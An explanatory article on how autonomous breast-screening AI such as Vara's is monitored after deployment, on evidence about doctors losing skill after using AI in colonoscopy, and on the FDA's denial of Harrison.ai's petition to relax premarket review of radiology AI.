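Vara's software can now clear normal mammograms without a radiologist, and the company has a monitoring system called ATMON. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*, ATMON sets each site's operating point (in effect, its threshold) and tracks hardware changes and daily performance signals. If the signals move outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists. Vara says it also monitors system health, cancer detection and recall rates. MedTech Dive reports that more than half of Germany's screening programme uses the company's software, for over 250,000 screenings a month.

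Signals like these should reveal a sudden fault, such as a new mammography machine whose images get unusual scores. They are much less likely to reveal a gradual rise in missed cancers. Suppose a site screens 20,000 women a year and finds 128 cancers. In PRAIM, the German study of Vara's software, about 1.2% of the known cancers had a "normal" tag. If that share rose to 5% at this site and no radiologist read those mammograms, the site would find about five fewer cancers a year. That drop would be hard to distinguish from chance, which commonly moves the annual total by 11 in either direction.

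At the same rate, all the German sites together would find about 1,600 cancers a month, so pooling their data would reveal a general decline of this size within a few months. A decline at one site, or in one uncommon kind of cancer, would still be hidden in the total, and a weakness present since installation wouldn't show up as a change. A programme still depends on rereading and follow-up to find these failures.

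Returning to full reading also requires more radiologists. If the software clears 60% of examinations and two radiologists read the rest, switching it off multiplies the number of readings by 2.5. A site that has cut its staff may not manage that at short notice. The radiologists must still be good at reading without the software.

### Whether readers lose their skill

The best-known evidence that doctors can lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can mark possible growths on the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without such software at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4%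 to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network reports the drop as 6.0 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warns in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might explain the result. A heavier workload, for example, could lower detection without any loss of skill. The fall in detection remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but that doesn't rule out causes like workload.

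The researchers reply in The Hospitalist that the drop appeared in several centres and among most of the doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Problems at a single clinic are therefore unlikely to explain the drop, but something that affected all the centres at once still could. The researchers also report a larger drop in centres that started with higher detection rates. That could be partly chance, since an unusually good period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

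A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was taken away.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After removal |
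|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors clearly improved with the software. Once it was removed, neither group differed significantly from where it had started. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors still allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The software also hadn't helped the experienced doctors, who may have paid it little attention and so had less reason to lose their habits. The trial didn't count smaller polyps, so it couldn't detect a loss of skill at finding them.

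Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using the software for some patients when they examined others without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If the effect is real but fades after doctors stop using the software, both results could be right. Even so, if a hospital's software failed suddenly, its doctors would have no time to readjust.

Learning with computer-aided detection software may not be harmful either. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with it got better results in later colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors and used old records.

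Whether radiologists lose skill after working with AI is an open question. Sánchez's review, whose literature search ran to August 2026, included studies of doctors' unaided performance after they had worked with AI. Of the nine studies it appraises, only the Polish one examines lost skill, but the selection was not meant to be exhaustive and omits the Norwegian trial published in June. The experiments described earlier, in which mammography readers missed more cancers with the software's marks on screen, tested radiologists while they had the advice, not after it was removed.

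A hospital could hide the model's output on a random 5% of scans to see how well readers do without it. But in breast screening, a radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would read only 250 this way, with one or two cancers among them. A yearly test on a set of images with many known cancers, read without the software, would be more informative. The hospital could compare each radiologist's results with those from a test taken before installation. Each test would need different images of similar difficulty, because readers can remember cases.

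### What regulators require

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which sells radiology software, asked the FDA to let some manufacturers replace premarket review of new products with monitoring after sale. Under the proposal, described in the Federal Register (2025), a company with one cleared triage product could sell new ones without another 510(k) review. A company with a cleared detection or diagnosis product could likewise sell new products of either type. In return, the company would need a plan for monitoring after sale, along with transparency and training measures.

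In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai says the US could be short of as many as 42,000 radiologists by 2033, while AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks there. The company has nine FDA clearances covering 13 uses on chest X-rays and brain CT scans. It argues that the current rules suit such narrow tools better than software that checks for more than 100 findings at once. The argument is a serious one for hospitals where X-rays taken at night may wait a long time for a reader.

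The FDA denied the exemption request on 1 April 2026, after more than 45 public comments, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. One factor the agency considers in such cases is whether users can readily detect harmful changes in a device before anyone is hurt. The petition claimed that radiologists could. The FDA answered that the true diagnosis often isn't known until after the software has contributed to a wrong one, according to Carey in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The numbers for agreed negatives support the agency, because if a programme must reread thousands of mammograms to find one cancer that its radiologists and software both missed, its users can't readily detect such failures.

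The FDA also said that one clearance doesn't show that a company will test its next product properly. For one type of product, every application the FDA eventually cleared over several years had first been put on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance testing or results. Many of those companies already had a cleared product. Harrison.ai cites the same figure as a sign that the FDA's demands should be reconsidered. The figure alone doesn't show who is right. It would help to know how many holds uncovered a real weakness in the software and how many were resolved with better paperwork.

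RSNA opposed the petition, writing that failures in radiology AI may be silent and that monitoring after sale is still underdeveloped. It wants hospitals, as well as manufacturers, to be able to report problems directly to the FDA. The American College of Radiology took a less absolute position, listing conditions in case the FDA granted the petition (ACR, 2026). These included public summaries of each product and compulsory participation in an independent national registry that compares performance across hospitals. It also noted that US practices get no dedicated payment for checking or monitoring AI, and small practices may not be able to afford it.

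ACR seems mistaken in suggesting that, if only qualified radiologists may use the software, the FDA could ask for tests of the software alone and stop requiring evidence that readers improve with it. Harrison.ai favours a similar change. But the mammography readers who missed cancers that the software had left unmarked were qualified and experienced, and testing the software alone would not have revealed the problem.

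As an alternative to the exemption, the FDA pointed manufacturers to *predetermined change control plans*, in which a company describes updates in advance and can then make them without a new application for each one. RSNA wants these plans to be compulsory and stricter. The plans make it easier to fix a model, but a hospital may get a new version without a fresh FDA review, so it still has to run its own check.

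Vara's software is a Class IIb device under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. Manufacturers of devices in this medium-to-high risk category must collect performance data for as long as the device is in use and update a safety report at least once a year. They must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if a patient has died. Some products certified under the older rules can stay on the market until the end of 2028. The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk systems, but these don't yet apply to medical devices.

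The reporting deadlines start only when the manufacturer learns of an incident. If a woman's cancer is diagnosed 18 months after the software cleared her mammogram, someone at the screening programme has to look up the old score and tell the company.
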